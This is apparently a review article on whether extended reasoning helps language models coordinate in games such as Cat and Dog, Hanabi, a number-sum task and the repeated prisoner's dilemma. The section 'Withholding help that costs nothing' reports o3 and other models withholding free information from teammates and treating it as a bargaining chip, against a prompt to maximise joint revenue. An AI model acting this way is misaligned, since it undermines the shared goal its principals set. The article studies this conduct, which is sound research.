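|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 24.88 | 28.20 | 53.08 |
| None | Medium | 26.75 | 28.32 | 55.07 |
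| None | High | 24.61 | 28.98 | 53.59 |
| Maximise the joint payoff | Low | 24.91 | 29.36 | 54.27 |
| Maximise the joint payoff | Medium | 25.88 | 29.72 | 55.60 |
| Maximise the joint payoff | High | 25.69 | 29.46 | 55.15 |
| Maximise your own payoff | Low | 21.05 | 25.59 | 46.64 |
| Maximise your own payoff | Medium | 24.25 | 26.75 | 51.00 |
| Maximise your own payoff | High | 24.48 | 26.52 | 51.00 |

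Aharon and colleagues conclude that more reasoning improves neither side's payoff nor the total. For four of their five prompts, the joint payoff changed by about two points or less. With no extra instruction, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the joint payoff by half a point, with the model gaining 0.78 and the human losing 0.27.

When the model was told to maximise its own payoff, medium reasoning effort raised the joint payoff by 4.36 points, 3.20 of which went to the human. The paper's conclusion doesn't mention this exception. A plausible explanation is that a little more reasoning lets a selfish model work out that claiming the same disc as the other player lowers both payoffs. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so the gain could be partly chance. The gain also only brought the selfish model closer to what it earned with no instruction.

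Model size affected the joint payoff far more than reasoning effort did. With no extra instruction, the joint payoff was 47.28 for the 20-billion-parameter version and 60.56 for the larger one. Almost all of the gain went to the human partner, whose payoff rose from 18.81 to 32.03.

### Cat and Dog: when to give up on a signal

A good player should also notice when there is no focal point. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game called Cat and Dog. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner without having trained together or agreed on anything beforehand. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both for free. She can also pay 5 to remove the wall, or end the game. The players share every payoff, so neither can gain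 at the other's expense.

| What Alice does | What Bob does | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Nothing | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | 5 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses wrongly | −10 |

"On means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well, and each would earn the pair 10 if both players used it. But Alice and Bob have no way to agree on one. If Bob guesses, and reads her signal correctly with probability p, the expected payoff is

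10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall guarantees a payoff of 5 if Bob names what he sees. Signalling has a higher expected payoff only if 20p − 10 > 5, so p must exceed 0.75. With no shared convention, p is 0.5 and the expected payoff of signalling is 0, which is even worse than ending the game.

Suppose a share q of agents use "on means cat" and the rest use the opposite. Two agents drawn at random then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Signalling is worthwhile only if this exceeds 0.75, which requires more than about 85% of agents to use the same convention. A slight tendency to connect light with cats is therefore not enough.

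Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partners could be different models and that they should aim for good scores with such partners. Most of the models they tested signalled anyway. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that removing the wall was very safe. It then reasoned that an action usually goes with the first option, so the light should mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "the natural convention" was for the light to mean dog, as a kind of warning, and did not consider declining to guess.

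Models can also recognize that they need a shared rule and still choose different ones. In another test, models wrote programs to play a ten-round version with blue and red levers and square and circle signals. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the players needed a Schelling point and chose alphabetical order, so circle meant blue. Grok 4.1 Fast used the order in which the prompt listed the signals, so square meant blue. Both looked for a rule that any partner could derive from the description, but they chose opposite codes. Alphabetical order also varies by language. In German, the word for dog (*Hund*) comes before the word for cat (*Katze*).

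Models wrote programs to play the original Cat and Dog game. These programs averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles, but −0.51 when programs from different models were paired. Two programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote separately averaged −7.50 together, so even the same model did not reliably choose the same convention twice.

### What extra effort changed

For smaller models, more reasoning effort did not help and may have hurt. GPT-5 mini's average payoff over 100 games fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at the same levels, but each figure has a standard error of about 1, so they show no clear trend. Hayler and colleagues found that at higher effort both models more often imagined a convention that did not exist and assumed their partner would follow it.

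Larger and newer models moved in the other direction. The next table shows how many times out of 100 each model removed the wall when playing Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

If a partner reads Claude Opus 5's signals correctly half the time, the expected joint payoff rises from 0 at low effort to 3.7 at high effort, because 74% of games at that level guarantee a payoff of 5. These payoffs are calculated for one assumed partner. The table records only Alice's moves, not what the pairs earned.

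GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior hardly changed with reasoning effort, and at every level it removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which did so about 75% of the time. The two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, followed the best strategy without a convention. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess when they saw only a signal. The much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whatever the animal was, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal.

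A further test suggests that those two small models played well because they reasoned. Hayler and colleagues turned off reasoning in both models and used the models' internal probabilities to calculate how likely each action was. Both played markedly worse. So some reasoning can be essential here, even though more of it does not reliably help. A model needs only to conclude that another agent could just as well read the signal the other way. If it then keeps looking for a reason to prefer one reading, it may abandon that conclusion.

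### Playing with a copy

Two copies of the same model should find it easier to coordinate, since whatever seems natural to one should seem natural to the other. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, coordinated well with itself because it consistently used "on means cat". To test whether other models could do the same, Hayler and colleagues told them that an identical instance was playing the other role.

Most models got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched the light on for both animals. Bob learns nothing from a light that is on for both animals, so he guesses correctly half the time and the expected payoff of signalling is 0. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall for a dog about half the time, down from over 95%, and guessed more often when playing Bob.

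GPT-5.2 may have used the light to announce whichever animal it saw, which would explain its behavior. "On means cat" seems natural to an Alice who sees a cat, and "on means dog" to one who sees a dog. Hayler and colleagues don't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, knowing that its partner was a copy made the model more willing to rely on a convention, but it still didn't settle on a stable one.

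Copies do better when they only have to choose the same action. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran single-round games between copies of 13 models and told each player that the other was running the same model. They scored the joint payoff on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and −1 is the worst outcome. Most models scored above 0 when players were rewarded for choosing the same action. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game.

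When the players had to choose different actions, several open models scored below −0.5. Identical reasoning hurts in such a game because it leads both copies to pick the same action. Models had similar trouble with the battle of the sexes, where Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. Cat and Dog lies between these cases because the copies need the same code but must apply it from different roles and with different information.

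Sinishaw and colleagues did not vary reasoning effort, so their results can't show what reasoning contributed. The only model they label a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did not stand out in two-player games. It was among the two best in team games with two or three agents and two actions each, but lost most of that advantage when each agent had three actions.

### Agreeing on principles beforehand

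By reasoning, a model can recognize that it and its partner share no convention and that it should take the safe option. In a single round without messages, reasoning cannot create a convention, because the partner has to arrive at the same one separately. Reasoning helps more when the game itself leaves only one sensible interpretation. In a game that Hayler and colleagues call trampoline-tiger, Alice sees whether Bob's lever will release a trampoline or a tiger, and Bob sees only whether she jumps. Alice would jump only for a trampoline, so Bob can infer from her jump that he should pull the lever. Several models worked this out, although widely used learning algorithms often settle on never jumping and never pulling.

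For the harder cases, Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a few written principles and put them in every agent's prompt. Their hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any signalling code or division of roles that it could swap for an equally good one. This rules out both codes in Cat and Dog, although it doesn't mention the game. With this version in the prompt, every model they tested consistently removed the wall, and pairs of different models earned 5.

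With the principles in the prompt, extra reasoning effort also no longer hurt performance. GPT-5 mini averaged 4.47 at low effort, 4.88 at medium and 4.92 at high, and Grok 4.1 Fast earned 5.00 at every level. The principles helped less when models wrote programs, improving play mainly in Cat and Dog and one other game.

The same rule can make agents too cautious. Over ten rounds, players can build a convention by watching which signals led to correct guesses. Without the principles, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast earned 95.80 out of 100 in such a game, and two copies of GPT-5.2 earned 82.71. With them, both pairs paid to reveal the answer in every round and earned 50. In a game where two players must cross a fragile bridge one at a time, Grok's copies avoided damaging collapses when given the principles but more often got stuck, each waiting for the other to go first.

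## Does reasoning help agents that share a goal but hold different information?

In some games, such as Cat and Dog, each player's payoff is the joint payoff, so even a selfish player has no motive to defect. If a team does badly in such a game, its members must have drawn poor inferences, relied on conventions they did not share, or misread the situation.

Poor inferences are more likely when each member of a group knows something different. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same two strengths of candidate A, and each knows one strength of candidate B that the others don't. A looks better to each of them, although B has three strengths and A has two. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) defines it as a task in which the correct decision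 can be reached from the members' pooled facts but not from any one member's facts.

Human groups often fail such tasks because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. *Consilience* (2026) summarises HiddenBench, a test in which Li, Naito and Shirado had groups of language-model agents discuss such problems before deciding. Across 15 models, groups that together held enough information also settled on wrong answers, and models with stronger general reasoning were not reliably better at pooling what they knew. The test compared different models, so it does not show what happens when one model reasons more.

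### What a Hanabi hint means

The card game Hanabi restricts players to short hints, so they have to infer much more than agents in HiddenBench, who can say whatever they like. Two to five players try to build five piles of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Every player sees the others' cards but not their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Giving a hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit. It scores one point for each card on the piles, up to 25.

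A player can work out a hint's literal meaning by elimination. If a teammate points to your second card as your only red one, you also know your first card is not red. You can also combine hints. If one teammate identifies your 2s and another your green cards, you can find your green 2.

The harder inference concerns why the teammate spent a token. Suppose the red pile has reached 2 and a teammate tells you that one of your cards is red. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5, so eight red cards are left. If you can't see any of them, the chance that yours is a 3, the only red card that fits, is two in eight, or 25%. Now suppose that your teammate would give this hint nine times in ten if the card were a 3, and once in ten otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

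(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75.

The accuracy of this calculation depends on how accurately you model the teammate. If the teammate meant the hint as a warning not to discard the only red 5, playing the card loses a life and makes a perfect score impossible.

### Reasoning models score higher, but prompts can backfire

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi with three versions of the prompt. Each team consisted of separate copies of one model. Every model played ten games at each team size from two to five, and all models faced the same card orders.

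| Prompt | What it supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The current state of the game and the literal content of past hints | Reasoning models generally scored above 13, non-reasoning models below 10 |
| Sherlock | The remaining possibilities for every card, strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities | Most reasoning models improved, nearly all others got worse |
| Mycroft | The agent's own notes from its previous turn, in place of the deductions that the game software supplies | The four reasoning models tested lost 1.2 to 3.7 points compared with Sherlock |

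Teammates share a score, so the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models is a gap in joint payoff. The two groups differ in more than reasoning, but size alone does not explain the gap. Grok-3-mini, an xAI reasoning model, scored 18.0 in three-player games with the Sherlock prompt, while the larger Grok-3, which did not reason at length, was among the low scorers.

The Sherlock results show that asking for more reasoning doesn't have the same effect as training a model to reason. With the Sherlock prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9. Among the non-reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points and Grok-3 lost 3.9, and only Mistral Medium 3 avoided a loss. The instruction to calculate may not have caused these losses, because the prompt also added information and advice.

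Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 points with a prompt from an earlier benchmark that listed the possibilities for each card, and 15.4 when they removed the list. With the Sherlock prompt, which restored the list and told the model to work out probabilities from it, the model averaged 16.1. The list may therefore help only if the model uses it, although differences of about a point on a single deal could easily be chance.

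Mycroft tests whether a model can keep track of the game on its own. Scores fell by about 3.7 points each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and only 1.2 for o3. Much of the apparent poor teamwork in Hanabi may therefore come from losing track of the game, since a player that has lost track of what its teammate knows can't tell how that teammate will interpret a hint.

Even when the game software made the deductions for them, the best models averaged between 15 and 18 points. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23, and specialised programs playing with copies of themselves score above 23. The models tested were from 2025, so newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

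### One added step about the partner

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), an older study, comes closer to isolating reasoning about a partner because it tested the same model with and without a single step. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, has no built-in reasoning and played two-player Hanabi. Before choosing a move, it wrote an interpretation of its partner's actions and hints. After choosing, it answered a second prompt about whether the move could be a fatal mistake.

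| GPT-4-turbo playing with a copy | Hanabi score |
|---|---|
| Partner step and checking step | 13.33 |
| Checking step only | 10.33 |
| Neither | 4.33 |

Interpreting the partner raised the score by three points, and checking the move raised it by six. Without either step, the pairs lost all three lives before the end in every game. The larger gain therefore came from catching blunders, which has little to do with understanding a partner.

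The partner step also appeared to help in Collab Escape, where two agents repair generators while an adversary hunts them, and one agent may have to lure the adversary away from the other. The pair succeeded in 83% of games with the step and 50% without it, but Agashe and colleagues ran only three trials on each of two layouts, so the difference is two games out of six. In a companion game about catching an adversary, all positions were visible and the agents had less to infer. They always succeeded, with or without the step, but the step cut the average time from 4.75 turns to 3.5.

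Agashe and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4-turbo could play Hanabi with partners it had never played with before. They compared it with the Simplified Action Decoder, a program that had learned the game by playing with itself. The partners were two versions of a program trained to give hints based on what players can see rather than on private codes.

| Player | With a copy | With the first new partner | With the second new partner |
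|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.66 | 11.33 | 8.00 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.66 | 15.00 | 12.00 |

The specialised program did far better with a copy of itself and worse with unfamiliar partners, because its private conventions were useless to a partner that had not learned them. GPT-4-turbo kept roughly the same score, but each result is based on three games. Agashe and colleagues never tested GPT-4-turbo without the partner step in cross-play, so we don't know whether that step helped it adapt.

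Ramesh and colleagues found something similar with newer models. With the Mycroft prompt, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok-3-mini 14.9. Teams of o4-mini with one Grok-3-mini scored in between. Mixed pairs did far worse in Cat and Dog, probably because players must first agree on what its light means, while "this card is red" is already clear to every player.

### Ten agents and one number

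In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), agents cannot see one another's moves, unlike Hanabi players. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know how many others are playing, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

The standard strategy for one player, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, fails if everyone follows it. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 83. They all start at 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then all guess 12, 6, 9, 7 and 8. The last guess gives 80, which is too low, and they already know that 9 gives 90, which is too high. Agents that all guess the same number can only produce multiples of ten, so they will never reach 83. They would win if seven guessed 8 and three guessed 9, but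 no agent knows which number to guess.

Riedl used three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended the midpoint strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think step by step about what others might guess and to complement them. All three let agents write before answering, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of what they reasoned about.

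With GPT-4.1, the success rate did not differ significantly between prompts (200 groups per prompt). The next table shows the share of groups that hit the target with four other models.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

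Personas raised the success rate of every model in the table. Adding thinking about others to the personas raised the larger Llama's rate by two points and lowered the other three models' rates. Most of these figures are based on about 100 groups, so differences of a few points are weak evidence of a real effect, and even Qwen3's drop from 71% to 58% is at the edge of what chance could produce.

Still, the pattern makes sense, because the agents need to differ from one another and a persona makes them differ without any reasoning. Randomness may do the same. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes answers more random, increased the odds of success by about 50%.

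The instruction did change how the GPT-4.1 groups behaved. Agents took on more distinct and stable roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others. The guesses of three agents, taken together, also helped predict the group's next error, which they did not do under the other prompts. Riedl argues that this kind of structure improves performance. In his analysis, groups did significantly better when their agents' behavior was both aligned and complementary, although neither quality predicted success on its own. But the instruction's estimated effect on success through greater complementarity was small, with a 95% interval that just reaches zero.

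Qwen3 had a more basic problem in that its written reasoning often repeated itself and never reached an answer. An agent that had heard "too low" after guessing 8 and "too high" after guessing 9 would look for a whole number between them, find none and reread the instructions, overlooking that the other agents' guesses had changed too. In other cases the agent considered the others' guesses but still didn't reach an answer. In one trace, it considered guessing 9 in case the others' guesses added up to 8, then said it didn't know. Other agents recognised that the group was oscillating but still could not settle on a number.

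Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity" and attributes it to agents failing to stop when more thought could not resolve the uncertainty. He reduced the problem by adding a line to the prompt that told agents to repeat their last guess if they had re-evaluated a guess more than once. The Qwen3 results in the table include this line. The paper describes Qwen3 as a reasoning model, but the version it names belongs to the Instruct 2507 series. Ramesh and colleagues chose a smaller model from that series because it was not a reasoning variant. The loops are therefore weaker evidence about models trained to reason at length than about explicit reasoning in general.

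Thinking harder about others can also fail because the others reason to a different depth. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that reason about a partner from agents that also consider the partner's reasoning about them. They found that agents coordinated worse when their depths differed, because an agent reasoned too little or too much about the other. Their remedy is an agent that estimates its partner's depth from the partner's earlier moves and uses that estimate to predict the partner's next move. Agents can't make this estimate in Riedl's game because they don't see each other's moves.

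However, training on one shared-goal game can improve performance in another. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on ratings of Hanabi moves, which raised its Hanabi score with the Sherlock prompt from about 4.8 to 12.3. They then tested it on the plain version of Riedl's task, which was not part of its training. In two sets of 200 games, its success rate rose from about 61% to 72%.

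### Withholding help that costs nothing

In all these games, the rules gave every player the same score. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests a weaker kind of shared goal, one set only by the prompt. Ten copies of a model play 20 rounds. They hold 100 pieces of information between them, and each agent always has two tasks that require four pieces each. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like for free, and a sender keeps its own copy. A completed task earns revenue for the agent that submits it. All agents are prompted to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

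Sending a piece therefore raises the joint payoff and leaves the sender's own revenue unchanged. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately completes 204 tasks. The study automated either the requests or the replies to find out where models fall short of this. The first three columns of figures show completed tasks as a percentage of 204. The last shows how many of the agents' written "private thoughts" explicitly mentioned withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first.

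| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated | Thoughts about withholding or leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
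| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

When replies were automatic, o3 came close to the maximum output, so it was able to request pieces and submit tasks. Its output fell sharply when it controlled the replies. The study concludes that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini chose to withhold information.

For o3-mini, that conclusion is doubtful. It almost never wrote about withholding, even though it completed only 27 tasks on average in those runs. Automating its requests should have made the work easier, but it cut output to a third of the normal level. The agents then still answered 76.5% of requests truthfully, but submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they already had every piece. Failing to submit a finished task isn't withholding, and the many incoming requests may have distracted the agents from their own work. The same applies in part to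 o3, which submitted 42.6% of the tasks it could complete.

But o3 also wrote about bargaining, which could be a sign of selfishness. An agent that cares only about its own revenue gains nothing by refusing a request unless it expects something in return. Some of o3's thoughts suggest that it misunderstood the rules. In one, it recommended waiting for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need", although senders always kept their pieces. The example prompt in the paper calls sending a "transfer" and doesn't state that the sender keeps a copy, though an agent could have seen from its own list that it still had the piece. In another, o3 called a piece with a value of 100 a great bargaining chip, although every task paid the same regardless of its pieces' values.

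The setting may also have suggested a market to the agents. The study describes the environment as having no financial framing, but the prompt placed the agents in a company and showed them a board with everyone's revenue in dollars. In the paper's sample message history, agents already offer one another swaps. An agent that expects its partners to trade has some reason to hold back pieces, even if giving them away would be better for everyone.

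Three changes to the setup help separate the explanations. In normal play, groups of o3 completed 34 tasks on average. Hiding the revenue board, public messages and the agents' earlier thoughts raised the average only to 42, a difference within the margin of error, so rivalry over the ranking is unlikely to be the main cause. Telling agents what to do (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready) raised the average to 63 without changing any payoff. Paying the sender $1,000 per piece of information, a tenth of what a task earned, raised it to 100.

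A mistaken belief that the task was a negotiation explains more of o3's behavior than selfishness does, although both may have contributed. The effect of the payment is consistent with o3 caring about its own revenue, but the payment also makes it clear that sending is desirable, so it could equally have corrected a misreading. And if o3 had consistently maximised its own revenue, it would have sent everything once it was paid to, and the group would have completed close to 204 tasks instead of half that number.

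The private thoughts can't establish whether reasoning helps these agents. The prompt requires the model to write them in a field that comes after the list of actions, so the model may use them to justify what it has already decided. They are also separate from the hidden reasoning that o3 produces before it answers.

Models can also reason in favor of sharing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, wrote that it was answering two teammates' requests first "to build goodwill". It also volunteered pieces, sending more in total than others had requested. Its groups completed 161 tasks, nearly five times as many as o3's. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, rarely wrote about leverage and reached 82% of the ceiling once the prompt spelled out what to do. GPT-4.1 mini, a non-reasoning model, scored lowest and struggled even when every request got an automatic reply. The study did not compare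 the same model with and without reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning caused either the sharing or the withholding. It does show that two models can reason at length about the same instruction and reach opposite conclusions about whether to help.

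## Can reasoning lead a model to cooperate with a partner who returns cooperation?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has its own score, and a self-interested player defects if there is only one round. But if the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did earlier. Even a self-interested player can then earn more points by cooperating, which also raises the joint payoff.

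### When cooperation pays a selfish player

Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma pays 8 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 to a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another. The partner cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for good, a strategy known as grim trigger. A player that always cooperates with this partner can expect

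8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8 / (1 − δ).

A player that defects now gets 10 points in this round and 5 in every later one, so it can expect

10 + 5δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if 8 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 5δ, which means

δ ≥ (10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = 0.4.

Defecting gains a player 2 points once but loses them 3 points in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the expected number of later rounds is at least two thirds.

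A known last round undermines this. If both players know that the game has ten rounds, neither can lose future cooperation by defecting in round 10, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 9 can then change round 10, so they defect in round 9 too, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. By this reasoning, called backward induction, each player ends up with 50 points instead of the 80 that steady cooperation would bring.

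The argument works only if each player expects the other to follow it. Against a partner known to play grim trigger, a selfish player does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which earns 82 points, compared with 55 for defecting in every round.

When the end is uncertain, players can't reason backward from a known last round. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but so can mutual defection, because cooperating with a partner who always defects earns 0 instead of 5 and doesn't change what the partner does later. There are also many equilibria between these two, including some in which one player does better than the other. A player therefore can't decide what to do from the payoffs and δ alone.

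To reason its way to cooperation, a model has to infer its partner's strategy from the partner's moves, estimate how long play will last, and compare the value of cooperating and defecting. These steps depend on one another. Suppose a player thinks its partner plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. The player can open by cooperating, then defect from then on if the partner defects. Compared with defecting from the start, this loses 5 points against the defector. Against grim trigger, it gains 25 points if δ is 0.9, but only 1 point if δ is 0.5. Opening with cooperation therefore does at least as well on average if q is at least 1/6 in the longer game, or at least 5/6 in the shorter one.

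A partner might also cooperate whatever happens. Defecting against such a partner earns 10 points a round instead of 8 and doesn't reduce later payoffs. At δ = 0.9, a player that always defects can expect a total of 100 points instead of 80, but the partner's expected total drops from 80 to 0, so the joint payoff falls from 160 to 100. Knowing more about the partner can therefore lead a selfish player towards cooperation or away from it.

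### Tournaments with a short or a long future

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond to the expected length of play. They entered models from Google and OpenAI in tournaments against ten standard strategies, including grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Each tournament began with two copies of each strategy and model, 24 agents in all, and every agent played every other. There were five phases, and between phases high-scoring agents gained copies while low-scoring agents lost them. In the prompt, the researchers gave the models the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after each round. They told the models to maximise their total score and required them to write a rationale before each move.

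Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got 0. With these payoffs, grim trigger deters defection if δ, the chance that the match continues after each round, is at least 0.5. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, so a player can defect once, cooperate while the partner retaliates in the next round, and then return to mutual cooperation. This gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so tit-for-tat deters it only if δ is at least 2/3. Cooperating with tit-for-tat is best when each round has a 10% or 25% chance of ending the match, because δ is then 0.9 or 0.75. When that chance is 75%, δ is 0.25, and no retaliation is harsh enough to deter defection.

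| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Google model cooperates | OpenAI model cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

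Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the calculation predicts for a selfish player. It mostly cooperated when the game was likely to last many more rounds, and almost never did when the game was likely to end soon. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where cooperation was least advantageous, and it died out there. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the models are small ones from 2025 or earlier. Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of repetition on cooperation did not depend on the probability that the game would continue, and they note that earlier studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma had found the same.

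Both newer models cooperated conditionally in the longer games. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again at least 98% of the time. After a round in which the partner had exploited them, Gemini cooperated 3.4% of the time in the 10% tournament and GPT-4o mini 15.5%. They were less likely than tit-for-tat to return to cooperation after defecting against a cooperator. Tit-for-tat always does so, because it copies its partner's last move, whereas Gemini did so in 20.2% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 33.3%.

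In another tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, three models, including Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, faced only each other, a random player and a program that inferred its opponent's strategy. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini recognised that its opponents could reciprocate. A simpler explanation is that fewer of its opponents defected first, so it had fewer defections to retaliate against.

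### What the rationales contain

The models' written rationales show whether they at least mentioned the relevant considerations. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models code a random tenth of nearly 32,000 rationales. These models classified about three quarters of both Gemini's and OpenAI's rationales as considering the opponent. However, one required an explicit guess about the opponent's type, while the other accepted any reaction to the opponent's past moves.

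The models differed more in how they treated time. In the 75% tournament, 146 of 148 coded Gemini rationales referred to how long the match might last, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-4o mini. Mentioning the match's length didn't always go with more cooperation. OpenAI's models cooperated in 91.0% of the cases where they mentioned it and 83.7% of the cases where they didn't. Gemini's pattern depended on the tournament. With a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the cases where it mentioned the match's length and 81.6% of the others.

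One Gemini rationale contains all three steps. After its opponent cooperated six times in a row, Gemini wrote that the opponent was either an unconditional cooperator or a reciprocator such as tit-for-tat. It correctly calculated that a 25% chance of ending meant four more rounds on average. It then compared a single gain of 5 points with the likely loss of future cooperation, and cooperated.

The opponent was in fact playing win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1. A player that always defects against it alternately earns 5 and 1. That averages 3 points, the same as mutual cooperation, but the larger payoff comes first, so defecting has a higher expected total if the match could end after any round. Gemini's guess about its opponent was reasonable but wrong, and the mistake raised the pair's combined score. Cooperation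 earned them 6 points a round between them, while constant defection by Gemini would have averaged 3.5.

Another mistake gives some evidence that the rationales influence the moves. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini once calculated that the match would last four rounds on average. The correct figure was 1.33; four is the average for a 25% chance. Gemini concluded from its figure that cooperation would be worthwhile and cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. GPT-4o mini once cooperated after writing that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had defected in the previous round.

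Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model would be unlikely to make such errors if it were inventing a justification after making its choice. But a model already inclined to cooperate could also give a faulty reason for doing so. Every model had to write a rationale, so the study can't show how the models would have acted without one.

Gemini's correct reasoning about the short future helped Gemini but hurt the group. By the last phase of the 75% tournament, the only agents left were 16 copies of Gemini and 8 copies of a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. When nearly everyone defects from the start, each player earns about 1 point a round, compared with 3 when both players cooperate.

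### Reading a belief after every sentence

A model's written rationale does not show when the model decides. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, looked for the point at which a model's view of its partner changes its decision. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, play 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies, with the same payoffs as in the tournaments. The prompt stated a 70% chance of another round, listed up to ten past rounds, and asked what action "best serves your long-run interest".

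They then cut each piece of reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer multiple-choice questions about what kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer, which shows how its belief about the opponent and its decision develop as the reasoning gets longer.

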